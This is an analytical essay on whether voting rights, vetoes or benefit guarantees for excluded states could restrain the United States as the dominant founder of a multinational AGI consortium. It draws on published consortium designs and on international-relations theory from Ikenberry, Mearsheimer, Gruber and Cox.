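# Whether a Voice for Excluded States Can Restrain the Dominant Founder of an AGI Consortium

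## What an AGI consortium would offer the states outside it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. An AGI consortium is a project to build AGI that several governments own and oversee together. Researchers have published designs for one since at least 2023, mostly because they worry that one company or country will otherwise build AGI alone and answer to nobody else. The more detailed designs put the United States at the centre, which leaves open what the consortium would offer other countries. They do so because American companies lead the field and Washington would be unlikely to join a project it did not largely control.

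Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, quote OpenAI's definition, which covers systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), requires a system to do essentially all such tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise could. The more capable the system a definition requires, the more power the first to build one would gain.

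A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, so a consortium would essentially own a set of files. Anyone with those files and enough computers can run the model, regardless of the founding treaty's terms.

The dominant founder is the founding state that holds the most votes and controls most of the technology. In most proposals, this is the United States. Founding members, including the dominant founder, are the states that negotiate the consortium and hold reserved votes in it. All other states are excluded states, even those that join later on lesser terms. An excluded state that has not joined is a non-member. The consortium may still make promises to non-members.

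MacAskill's note lists limits on any single country's power among the main benefits of an international project, since they lower the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. He also says the United States would sign because the plan lets it "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controls. Both can be true, because a state can dominate most decisions and still face limits on a few. But the seats, votes and benefits offered to other states might only make that dominance easier to accept.

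### What outside states have to bargain with

Some states supply things that are essential for training frontier models, the most capable models of their day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) traces the supply chain. American firms design the chips and run the big cloud services. In between, the chain depends on ASML in the Netherlands, companies in Japan and South Korea, and above all TSMC in Taiwan, which plans to keep its most advanced capacity at home despite large American subsidies to build elsewhere. Britain and Canada have AI researchers and long experience of sharing intelligence with Washington. Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity.

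Most states have nothing comparable. Belfield looks for something the Global South might trade but suggests only possible candidates. One is training data, which might be exchanged for benefits much as poorer countries exchange genetic resources under biodiversity agreements. Another is the danger that AI misuse in Global South countries could pose to rich ones. He leaves their bargaining power to further research.

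A consortium may need a state and still not make it a founder. MacAskill makes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members because they are essential to the chip supply chain and therefore have "hard power". He leaves out Taiwan, home of the world's most important chip manufacturer, to raise the chance that China will join. Taiwan would be one of the excluded states, though it could apply later as an ordinary member. Belfield, who does not expect China to take part, counts Taiwan among the partners.

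### Four designs

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a single, highly secure facility with a world monopoly on advanced AI. Every signatory would ban large training runs on its territory, and members would keep advanced chips from states that stay out or break the rules. In return, all signatories would share the results, starting with scientific ones such as new medicines and later including the profits from general-purpose systems. Hausenloy and colleagues write that states that would otherwise be left out could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development".

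MAGIC proposes no voting rule or governing council. It suggests that many states could join its ban while few take part in the most advanced research, because states would still have reason to join without access to that research. A signatory could therefore expect an equitable share of the output but would have no stated way to contest what counts as equitable. The paper is short, though, and openly sets aside questions of political feasibility.

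Belfield, who wrote his paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025, is franker about who decides. His partnership would bring together the United States, its democratic allies and the large AI companies. He considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by funding, as at the International Monetary Fund, and thinks they all risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that allies "would be notified and consulted" while the US Government decides. They would keep what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Voice is any recognised means of influencing decisions from within, and exit means leaving an arrangement, refusing to join it or withdrawing what one supplies. Belfield expects exit to give allies some influence, since Washington would have to keep most partners more or less supportive. He offers less to states outside the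 partnership. He mentions sharing benefits with them only in a footnote, and says the newest chips might go first, or even exclusively, to the project.

The most detailed plan is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which takes its name from the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. It sorts the world into tiers:

- Nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the four chip-supply states.
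- Later members, China included if it wishes, which buy shares. Votes follow shares, with a bare majority for the United States.
- Non-members "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models and receive benefits, among them a reserved slice of the shares.
- Everyone else, whom the members cut off from AI-related trade.

A country gets a seat on the board of governors only if it provides more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and 1% of that is ten billion dollars. Few governments outside the founding group could pay that much.

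It is also unclear whether the reserved shares carry votes. If votes follow shares, non-members hold some. Yet the draft treaty text lists influence over decisions as something members receive beyond what non-members get, which suggests that the reserved shares pay only dividends. The members decide who is in good standing. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the research around the plan, describes the underlying idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs things day to day. Forethought does not currently plan to take the work further, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

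*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt the development of advanced AI instead of pooling it. Its Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, acts only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body below it. Each leading state therefore faces an equal that can block it, whereas the United States faces no such equal in the designs of Belfield and MacAskill.

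Third states gain much less from the arrangement. The council may invite selected ones to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they take no part in the decision. To carry out a medium-sized training run at home, a country would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Countries that refuse to sign would lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues allow the council to grow and expect places to go to states with significant power or specific leverage over AI.

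Excluded states also lose something under each of these designs. Under MAGIC and the draft treaty, they give up large training runs by signing. Under MacAskill's plan, they give them up to stay in good standing, and under Belfield's, the chips may go elsewhere. Most countries would lose little, since they could not have carried out such training runs anyway. A country with a serious AI industry would lose a lot, because a national programme is part of its outside option, meaning what it can get if the parties reach no agreement. It would give up bargaining power at the start in return for benefits that arrive later.

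### From consultation to veto

The word "voice" covers rights of very different strength. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Form of voice | What the holder can do | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give an opinion before the founder decides | Allies in the partnership that Belfield describes |
| Observer seat | Attend, read the papers and speak, without a vote | States invited to the council's debates in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
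| Vote | Add weight to one side of a decision | Countries that buy shares in the plan from Forethought |
| Blocking vote | Help to form a blocking minority, a group with enough votes to stop a decision | Smaller members acting together on the major decisions in the same plan, which need two-thirds |
| Veto | Stop a decision alone, whatever the others want | The United States and China on the Executive Council |

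A state with an ordinary vote can vote in every meeting for twenty years without ever changing a result. A blocking vote can change results, but unlike a veto, it requires the state to find partners each time, and the dominant founder can try to buy one of them off.

This ranking compares rights on paper, and only for the decisions they cover. A veto over the budget does not help a state that is worried about the release of a dangerous model. The ranking is also a poor guide to influence in practice. A founder may listen more to a state that makes chip-making machines but has only a right to be consulted than to a state that has a vote but supplies nothing. Blocking votes and vetoes also stop only formal decisions, so they do not restrain a founder that can act without one by running the model on computers it already controls. The enforcement gap is the difference between having a right on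 paper and having the power to make the state that holds the technology respect it.

Benefit guarantees do not belong in the table because they promise states money, access or security without a share in control. A non-member might draw a large dividend and use the consortium's models cheaply, yet have no part in deciding what those models do or who else may use them. For a poor country, this could well be a better bargain than a vote that never changes an outcome, since the dividend can pay for hospitals. But the country would also have no say in whether the dividend continues.

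### What governments had done by December 2026

No government had publicly adopted any of these designs by early December 2026. The closest project to a laboratory run by several governments is the European Future AI Lab, which leaves out the United States. On 2 December, the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presented it as a public-private effort for sovereign European AI research. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the lab will start with a little over €1 billion, should open in the second quarter of 2027, and is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

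This is a modest attempt at a better outside option. Belfield estimates that the infrastructure for a frontier training run in 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* takes a hopeful view of such efforts, arguing that middle powers can keep some freedom of action by working together, even though none can match American or Chinese AI on its own.

The United States has so far preferred looser arrangements, none of which gives a partner a share in an American model or a vote on its use. Pax Silica, an American-led group of about two dozen countries, works through non-binding commitments to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of a related American statement that they cannot also belong to China's rival framework. "To be part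 of everything is to be part of nothing," it reads. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, had just joined both. India later signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use "Super Intelligence" for scientific discovery and to widen researchers' access to computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026).

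Other governments have asked for oversight instead of ownership. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

China took a different route in July, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is cooperation and governance, not building AGI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at the launch, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." A month before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) found that the planned body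 would admit any sovereign state without a test of its values, but that nobody had yet settled who would pay and who would decide. A seat could therefore have meant anything from consultation to a veto.

### When a right constrains

No AGI consortium exists to observe, so the evidence has to come from the proposed rules and from older joint projects. A right held by other states constrains the dominant founder only if the founder would have acted differently without it and gave something up by complying. Legitimation means that voice makes dominance more acceptable to others without changing what the dominant state does.

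Suppose that a consortium votes to hold back a new model for three months of safety tests, and that every member, including the United States, votes in favour. The minutes would look the same under at least three different explanations. Washington may have already decided to wait, so that the other votes changed nothing. It may have wanted to release the model at once, but seen that it would lose and joined the majority to avoid embarrassment. In that case the other members' votes constrained Washington, which gave up three months of revenue and military advantage. Or the partners might have wanted six months, learned that Washington would accept three at most, and settled for three.

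An unbroken run of unanimous decisions is weak evidence of whether a founder is dominant or constrained. The founder may be getting its way on every vote, or it may be holding back proposals it expects to lose, which the record would not show.

A good compliance record is similarly weak evidence that the rules restrain the dominant founder. The founder has the most influence over how the consortium's rules are written, so it can be expected to agree mostly to rules it meant to follow anyway. High compliance may then show only that the rules required little of it. The informative cases are those in which the founder's interests changed after it signed, and a rule it would once have followed anyway came to conflict with them.

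If Washington gives way to the Netherlands, the cause may be the Dutch vote or the Dutch chipmaking machines. To credit the vote, one has to ask whether a state with the same vote but no such machines would have got the same result. Most excluded states would have only a vote, so this is the comparison that matters for them.

The test is strict, and it excludes persuasion, which defenders of joint projects value. Belfield argues that a partnership would force its members to produce evidence and discuss it, which should lead to better decisions than a secret national project would make. If allies persuade Washington that a model is unsafe, Washington acts differently, which may make the world safer. But a founder that has changed its mind gives up nothing it still wants, and it remains free not to listen the next time. Persuasion is a benefit of having a voice, but it does not constrain the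 founder. Evidence of constraint has to include what the founder wanted before others objected, what it did afterwards, and what it gave up as a result.

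## The view that shared institutions restrain a dominant founder

A state strong enough to dominate an AGI consortium is also strong enough to refuse limits on itself. Anyone who expects shared institutions to restrain it has to explain why it would accept limits and why it would keep to them later. The Princeton political scientist John Ikenberry gives the best-known explanation in *After Victory* (2000), a study of what the winners of major wars did with their power.

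### The bargain

The winner of a major war gains a sudden advantage in power. It can use that advantage to win every later dispute, withdraw from other states' affairs, or try to build an order that other states will still support when the advantage is gone. Ikenberry thinks winners have good reasons to prefer the last option, because defeated and exhausted countries recover, and a state that relies on force alone has to keep paying for it.

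Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, and they hesitate to cooperate until they have some protection against both. The winner offers this protection by agreeing to act through joint bodies and common rules, which limit how arbitrarily it can use its power. In return, the others take part willingly, and the winner has to do less to make them comply.

In a 2019 preface to *Po zwycięstwie*, the Polish edition of *After Victory*, Ikenberry explains the deal as a trade across time. The leader has more power than it needs today and wants to keep some of the benefit for later. The weaker states need help now, so they accept rules that favour the leader and hope to adjust them once they have recovered.

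Ikenberry argues that a wide gap in power makes this bargain more likely, because the leader has more to give away and the others have more to fear. If he is right, American dominance of AI does not by itself prevent real limits on the United States. He calls the order that this bargain produces constitutional because it limits "the returns to power". For example, a party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner cannot use its time in office to make the victory permanent. In a consortium with similar limits, the United States might win most of the votes on how to use the models and still be unable to use them against the other members.

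The historical support is weaker than the theoretical argument. Ikenberry examines three settlements, and only the one after 1945 comes close to the pattern. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed, and he attributes the failure of 1919 largely to Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and to missed opportunities. The Soviet threat could also explain the success of the post-1945 settlement, because it gave the allies a reason to stay together whatever the rules were.

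The 1990s offered a better test. Many realists, who hold that power drives relations between states, expected American alliances to loosen once the Soviet Union was gone. The alliances held, and Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, credited binding institutions and American restraint. But other states might also have stayed in the alliances because the United States had become too strong to oppose. Both explanations predict that the alliances would last. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted that such institutions effectively limit a hegemon.

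Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, asks why the United States accepted a multilateral alliance in Europe but dealt with its East Asian allies one by one. Part of his answer is that it wanted less from East Asia. In Europe it wanted to unite the continent, support centrist governments and build a barrier against communism, none of which it could do by force. It therefore had to bargain, and it gave up some freedom of action. Yet he adds that even in Europe "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal". The United States seems to have accepted limits where it needed its allies' consent, but only fairly small ones.

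### What should make the limits hold

A powerful state can back out of an agreement it has signed. Ikenberry's argument relies on several processes that should make this harder over time.

On this view, shared institutions restrain a dominant founder partly by giving other members regular access to its decisions. Foreign governments can influence the leader's policy both through joint bodies and in its capital. Ikenberry's *Getting Hegemony Right* discusses a 1990 bestseller that treated Japanese lobbying in Washington as a scandal. Ikenberry thinks the lobbying was one of the strengths of the American system, because a country that can influence policy from inside has less reason to organise against it. In an AGI consortium, access would mean board seats and perhaps allied scientists on the staff. Partners could then argue, delay decisions and find American allies for their position, but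 they would have much less power than a veto would give them.

Leaving should also become harder over time. Companies, ministries and armies invest in an arrangement and plan around it, so a break hurts more people each year, and those people lobby against it. The same could happen in a consortium as hospitals and tax offices in member states came to depend on its models. But Belfield expects the computing clusters of his allied partnership to be in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them. After a break, the United States would still have the buildings, chips and model weights, while its partners would have to find another supplier. Twenty years of shared investment could therefore make leaving much harder for the partners than for the founder.

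Ikenberry's best example of binding is the European Coal and Steel Community. France wanted protection against a German revival, so the two countries and their neighbours pooled the industries on which rearmament depended. A plan to pool AGI is similar, but it would have to restrain a founder that is already dominant, whereas West Germany was a defeated country under occupation when the talks began.

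Democracy provides much of the remaining restraint. Outsiders can watch a democracy make policy, and its courts, parties and press make abrupt changes harder. Ikenberry blames the failure of the 1815 guarantee on the lack of democracies, and above all on the personal and eccentric foreign policy of Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose promises nobody could rely on. But an AGI project would probably be secret, and secrecy would hide most of what outsiders could otherwise watch. The United States was a democracy when, as Belfield recalls, its government hid the funding of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress.

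### Why weaker states would join

Weaker states also take a risk by joining, because they tie themselves to a country that could dominate them when they might do better to wait for its power to decline. In a 1996 article on the Maastricht Treaty, which set up Europe's monetary union, the political scientist Joseph Grieco offered an explanation for why they join anyway. His "voice opportunities" thesis holds that states that are weaker but still have some influence will seek rules that let them make their concerns heard and so soften the stronger partner's dominance.

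Germany was becoming the strongest power in Europe after the Cold War, and its central bank already strongly influenced its neighbours' interest rates. As Ikenberry summarises the argument, other European states supported economic and monetary integration partly to watch and contain Germany. They would have to live with German power anyway, and monetary union at least gave them a say in it.

The same reasoning could lead Japan or the Netherlands into an AGI consortium. American AI will affect them whether they join or not, so a seat with modest influence may be better than none. But Grieco's thesis explains why states ask for a voice, and a state can get one and still lose every important argument. The thesis is also about states that already have some influence. A country with no chips, little money and few researchers has the same reason to want a voice but much less chance of getting one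 written into the rules.

### Four leaders instead of one

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, apply a similar idea to an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The project's board would probably decide whose instructions the AI follows. If AI improved itself quickly enough, the project could automate almost the whole economy and disarm other countries without bloodshed. They call this speculative but plausible, and conclude that it matters a great deal whether one person could capture the project.

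Their case for involving several governments includes a very simple model. Suppose there is a 20% chance at any given time that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. With one leader in charge, the chance of an attempt to make the project autocratic is 20%. If *n* leaders would all have to cooperate, and their inclinations are unrelated, the chance falls to 0.2 to the power *n*. For four leaders, that is 0.16%.

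The advantage holds up over time. Across ten successive sets of leaders, each drawn independently, the chance of at least one bad set is about 89% with a single leader and 1.6% with four. The 20% chance that any one leader is bad is a guess, but at 10% or 30%, four independent leaders would still be far safer than one.

The low combined risk depends heavily on the locks being independent. Leaders face the same wars and economic crises, and the same political movements can win in several countries within a few years. Washington could also put pressure on its partners, many of which rely on it for defence. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock that pushes all four leaders the same way, and each leader's overall risk stays at 20%. The combined risk is then about 5.1%, more than thirty times the 0.16% for independent locks. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shock, so adding a fifth or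 sixth leader of the same kind would barely reduce it.

Each leader must also be able to stop the project alone. If the founder needs only one willing partner out of three, the chance is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 9.8%. More members raise that chance, because the founder has more governments to try.

| Who must cooperate | Chance of an autocratic attempt with enough support |
|---|---|
| One leader | 20% |
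| Four leaders, with unrelated inclinations | 0.16% |
| Four leaders, with a 5% chance of a shock that moves them all | about 5.1% |
| The founder and any one of three partners | about 9.8% |
| Four leaders with a block and a non-member without one | 0.16% |
| Five leaders, each with a block | 0.032% |

Non-members add no protection unless they can block something themselves. If the founder can run the model on its own computers, the risk returns to 20%, however many leaders sit on the board.

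The model also covers only autocracy, but excluded states face a broader danger. Four democratic leaders could agree to keep the best models from everyone else, or to charge heavily for them, and their voters might well approve. Because founding members share an interest in the consortium's monopoly, their vetoes could protect them against a rogue American president without helping excluded states such as Kenya or Brazil.

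MacAskill and Hadshar mainly argue for restraint by a few strong partners, and do not want to share formal power much more widely. They argue that replacing one ruler with a coalition representing a hundred million people makes the number of people represented a hundred million times larger, while expanding that coalition to the whole world adds comparatively little. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. For excluded countries, they recommend large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, partly because frightened governments might steal the weights or attack.

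### Having to explain a decision

Belfield's version of the argument is less demanding, since it relies on discussion with allies who have no votes. Secrecy led to some expensive mistakes during the Cold War, including the American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Partners who could question the evidence might catch such errors earlier.

That would still be persuasion and not constraint, but Belfield's proposal would also reduce the founder's secrecy. Members would need to know when a large training run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. A president planning a surprise move against a rival would have to either involve several governments and companies in the plan or deceive them, both of which are harder than giving an order within one national project. Belfield also suggests giving adversaries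 some of this information, including edited safety results, so that they have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

This benefit could reach even excluded states with no seat, since they too could use a secret that a partner leaked or shared. It lasts only as long as the founder keeps its partners informed. American agencies would run the project's security, which would give them a respectable reason to restrict access whenever a disagreement became serious.

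### Iraq and the withdrawals

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was an awkward case for Ikenberry. The United States, a democracy that had invested in its alliances for half a century, went to war over the objections of several close allies. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration had already declined a European offer to act under NATO's mutual-defence clause. Ikenberry writes that the administration had come to see the postwar institutions as more of a burden than a help.

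He responded by dividing his theory into a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the institutions prevent the United States from departing drastically from the rules, or make it very difficult. In the weak version, the United States can break the rules whenever it likes but loses legitimacy and cooperation when it does. He found the weak version somewhat more plausible. He now says there is no evidence that formal rules lock states in much as a constitution binds a government at home.

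The United States invaded Iraq despite its allies' objections, so those objections did not constrain that decision. They did make the war harder to conduct. As Ikenberry pointed out in 2005, Washington had no pool of NATO troops to draw on and had to rely on persuasion and pressure to keep its coalition together. The objections could count as a constraint only if these difficulties changed a later decision. Ikenberry thinks they may have, and reads Bush's second term as a partial retreat from acting alone. That is possible, though the war was going badly by then, which would have made any government more cautious.

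Donald Trump's first term damaged the theory further. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry calls that term a "radical assault" on the postwar order. In the preface from the same year, he admits that the theory had left out domestic politics. It assumed that the leading state would keep wanting to lead, but voters had chosen a president who did not see the bargain as worth keeping. He also found signs of resilience, since NATO had survived and most of the institutions still operated with American participation.

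Trump's second term has been a harder test. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the UN's framework convention on climate change. That June, *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (Gordon, 2026) described a growing consensus among Americans that the old order was "dead and buried".

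These withdrawals are hard to reconcile with the strong version. The United States had belonged to the WHO since 1948, long enough for any disadvantages of leaving to build up, and a president still withdrew it by executive order. The weak version is consistent with these cases, but perhaps only because it claims so little. Almost any withdrawal has some disadvantages for the state that leaves, so it is nearly always true that breaking the rules does too. Those disadvantages restrain the founder only if they are large enough to stop it, and in these cases they were not.

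Neither the 2025 orders nor the 2026 memorandum took the United States out of NATO or the International Monetary Fund. Defenders of the theory could reasonably say that the country stayed in the institutions it had most to lose by leaving. It might lose just as much by leaving a consortium that controlled its supply of advanced chips. But then much of the restraint would come from fear of losing the chips, and it is unclear how much the institution would add.

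### A leader that expects to pull further ahead

Ikenberry's bargain depends on what the leader expects to happen to its power. A state that foresees its own decline has good reason to set up rules that will still protect it when it is weaker. In 2005 Ikenberry expected the rise of China and India to give Washington this incentive. But he noted that American officials would have reason to reduce their commitments if they thought their country's dominance would last forever.

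Suppose the leader loses 10 units by respecting its partners' rights in each year it is ahead, and the same rules save it 40 units in each year it is behind. It gains from the bargain if it expects to be behind more than one year in five. If it expects never to be behind, its only gain from the rules is whatever cooperation they bring today.

AGI could create this exception. In a scenario that MacAskill and Hadshar take seriously, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and a small lead grows into an overwhelming one. A leader that believed this would not expect to grow weaker, so it would see no need to insure against decline. It would also need less consent from its partners once its own systems could do their work. Ikenberry's two reasons for restraint would fade together, perhaps within a few years, whereas the habits and investments that are supposed to bind the leader took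 decades to build up after 1945.

The theory still has some force while the outcome is unclear. Washington cannot be certain that it will build AGI first, that its lead will last or that progress will be fast. Limits on whoever wins would therefore insure it against losing, and it still needs foreign machines, money and talent. During this period, partners could hope to get real rights in exchange for their help. If progress is slow and rivals stay close, Ikenberry's conditions might hold for a long time.

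That makes one feature of MacAskill and Hadshar's proposal risky for the weaker members. They want the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. They reason, sensibly, that nobody yet knows how to design a government for a world with AGI, and that people will understand the problem better later, with AI to help them. After 1945, weaker states could look forward to renegotiating because they expected to recover. In an AGI consortium, the founder's position may be the one that improves, so the talks would open when it needed its partners least.

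## The view that giving others a voice mainly legitimises dominance

A founder that expects to need its partners less each year may still want to give them a voice. It gives up little by doing so if it can get its way on everything important, and including them may make other governments less inclined to resist, build a rival project or steal the weights. Other states would then be accepting an arrangement that the United States would have run in much the same way without them.

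MacAskill's plan gives this suspicion some support. Forethought lists greater legitimacy as one advantage of an international project over a purely American one, and denies companies a vote partly for the same reason. It also expects the US government to accept the terms easily, since "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". The plan limits American control over a few major decisions, but sceptics think the US would abandon such limits as soon as they hurt its interests.

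### Rules that follow power

The simplest argument comes from realism. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power, so the rules have little independent effect. He describes Cold War NATO as basically an American tool for managing power, and credits the peace in Europe to the balance between the two superpowers. If he is right, voting shares in an AGI consortium would mostly reflect how powerful each member was when it signed, and states that later grew stronger would rewrite or ignore the shares.

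Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would spend resources on expanding institutions if those institutions lack significance. By their account, Mearsheimer's answer is that American policymakers dislike realism and are blinded by ideology. That is possible, but the spending is easier to explain if institutions help major states legitimise their dominance.

Schweller makes the more precise objection that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states", a claim he, Jervis and Nau argue over in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters from 2002. Strong states can lend an institution the power to bind weak ones, but it is then their instrument, and an institution independent of them lacks the power to bind them.

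The dilemma leaves out the other members. An institution with no power of its own could still help twenty governments act together, and if each held something the founder wanted, the founder might have to listen. Schweller seems to be right about states that hold nothing the founder wants.

Jervis concedes that institutions are too weak to restrain a major power at the moment of decision. He thinks they influence it earlier, by changing what it wants and which tools it has. For instance, officials get used to cooperating through established channels. His best example is that Germany has no nuclear weapons. He attributes much of this to how NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discussed nuclear policy, met many of West Germany's needs for security and status.

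But West Germany was the weaker partner. It received a voice in the alliance's nuclear policy and did not build its own bomb, which suited Washington. A seat in an AGI consortium could similarly persuade Japan or South Korea to give up its own frontier programme. Jervis admits that the United States' power and insularity let it resist much of this influence. His mechanism would restrain an American president mainly if the United States had put all its frontier work into the consortium, leaving no national programme to fall back on.

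Schweller replied that Jervis's argument is very hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say that states would have broken more rules without the institutions. He proposed a test. If institutions change what states want, members should break the rules less often over the decades, even as the leading state declines. The American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 from bodies the country had belonged to for decades count against Jervis on that test, though one country under one president is a small sample.

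### Joining because staying out is worse

If institutions do so little to restrain the strong, weaker states need some other reason to join. Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that some states join an institution voluntarily even though they are worse off than before it existed. They join because the others can go ahead without them, which he calls "go-it-alone power", and because the old situation is no longer available once the institution exists.

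The table applies this to an AGI consortium. Each side ranks three outcomes, and 3 is the best.

| Outcome | Excluded state | Dominant founder |
|---|---|---|
| No consortium | 3 | 1 |
| Consortium, and the state joins | 2 | 3 |
| Consortium, and the state stays out | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the founder proposes the consortium, a state agrees or refuses to join, and the founder then decides whether to go ahead. If the state refuses, the founder still prefers a consortium without it to no consortium, so the founder goes ahead and the state gets its worst outcome. A state that foresees this will join. It signs freely, and its parliament may ratify by a wide margin, but it is still worse off than if nobody had proposed the project.

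The result changes if the founder needs this particular state. Suppose the state makes a machine that nobody else can make, so a consortium without it is worth 0 to the founder instead of 2. The state's refusal would then end the project, because the founder prefers no consortium to a useless one. The state can therefore refuse and keep its best outcome, or demand large concessions for agreeing. Most excluded states lack this leverage because they make no such machine.

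The same reasoning explains why a founder might offer some voice but not much. The founder only has to make joining better than staying out, so the worse exclusion is, the less voice it needs to offer. It can improve membership or make exclusion worse, and MacAskill's plan does both. The draft treaty from Forethought lets members buy frontier chips and cuts countries not in good standing out of AI-related trade.

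Gruber's main evidence comes from the European Monetary System, which linked its members' exchange rates from 1979. *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (Gruber, 1999) argues that Italy and Britain preferred the earlier floating rates and joined only because France and Germany could have created the system without them. Gruber's *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* finds the same defensive motive in developing countries that joined trade blocs, with the North American Free Trade Agreement as a leading case.

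The British case does not fit the theory neatly. Britain kept the pound out of the exchange-rate mechanism, the core of the system, until 1990 and left it two years later, so a large economy could evidently stay outside for more than a decade. It is also hard to establish what a government would have preferred under conditions that no longer exist, and ministers who say they had no choice may be blaming foreigners for a policy they wanted. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join but rejects his explanation for the growing strength and number of institutions.

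For AGI, it is harder to say what would happen without a consortium. The losing states in Gruber's account compare membership with the old status quo. MacAskill compares it with an American government building AGI alone, in which case other countries would have little control and might lose all their power. If that is the realistic alternative, joining could leave an excluded state better off, because technical progress would have ended the old status quo and the consortium would only have reduced the harm.

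A weaker form of Gruber's argument still holds despite this objection. The state still joins because it fears what would happen if the founder built AGI alone, and the founder partly decides how bad that would be. A long list of signatories would therefore be poor evidence that the terms were fair.

### Opposition brought inside

Gruber's reluctant members know that they have lost something. Robert Cox, a former International Labour Organization official, thought that membership could also change what they asked for. He drew on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used the concept of hegemony to explain how a ruling class could govern mostly by consent. Hegemony is a form of leadership that others come to accept as serving the general interest. The leading group makes real concessions to obtain this consent, but none that affect the basis of its own power.

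*Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales*, the Spanish translation of a 1983 essay by Cox, applies Gramsci's idea of hegemony to international organisations. Cox argued that the dominant state secures agreement by consulting second-rank powers first and then seeking the consent of at least some poorer countries. Whether votes are weighted or equal, an informal structure of influence lies beneath them. The organisations also recruit able people from poor countries, many of whom arrive hoping to change the system and end up helping to run it. Gramsci called this *trasformismo*, after the Italian practice of bringing opposition politicians into the governing majority.

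Organisations can absorb an idea in the same way. Cox's example was "self-reliance", which began as a demand for development independent of the world economy. International agencies adopted the term, and it came to mean support for do-it-yourself welfare programmes in poor countries.

Parts of MacAskill's plan fit this description closely. In Forethought's sequence, a small group of democracies forms a coalition and reaches an agreement with Washington, and only then are other countries invited. The stated aim is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity". A country that began by asking who would control AGI might, some years later, be negotiating over its dividend. This could happen without any deception, as its best engineers went to work for the project and its diplomats became experts on the formula for dividing the shares.

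Cox's argument can be made to fit almost any outcome, because a defeat for opponents can be read as domination and a gain as absorption by the leader. But Gramsci's limit on concessions offers a way to test it. Larger dividends and cheaper access would be consistent with Cox, since they leave the founder in charge. He would be wrong if members from outside the founder's circle got the founder to give up sole control of the weights or accept a ban on a military use it valued.

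### Ordinary votes and emergency control

The political scientist Randall Stone gives formal votes more credit in *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), which distinguishes three kinds of power. Structural power comes from good outside options, formal power from votes and vetoes, and informal power from the ability to get results outside the normal channels. A state that could easily leave cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would badly hurt it. Members therefore make an unwritten exchange in which weak states get more formal control in ordinary times than their strength would earn them, and the leading state gets temporary control when its interests are intense.

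A vote has some value under this arrangement, but it matters least when the leading state has the most at stake. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) concludes that informal mechanisms mainly serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect weak ones.

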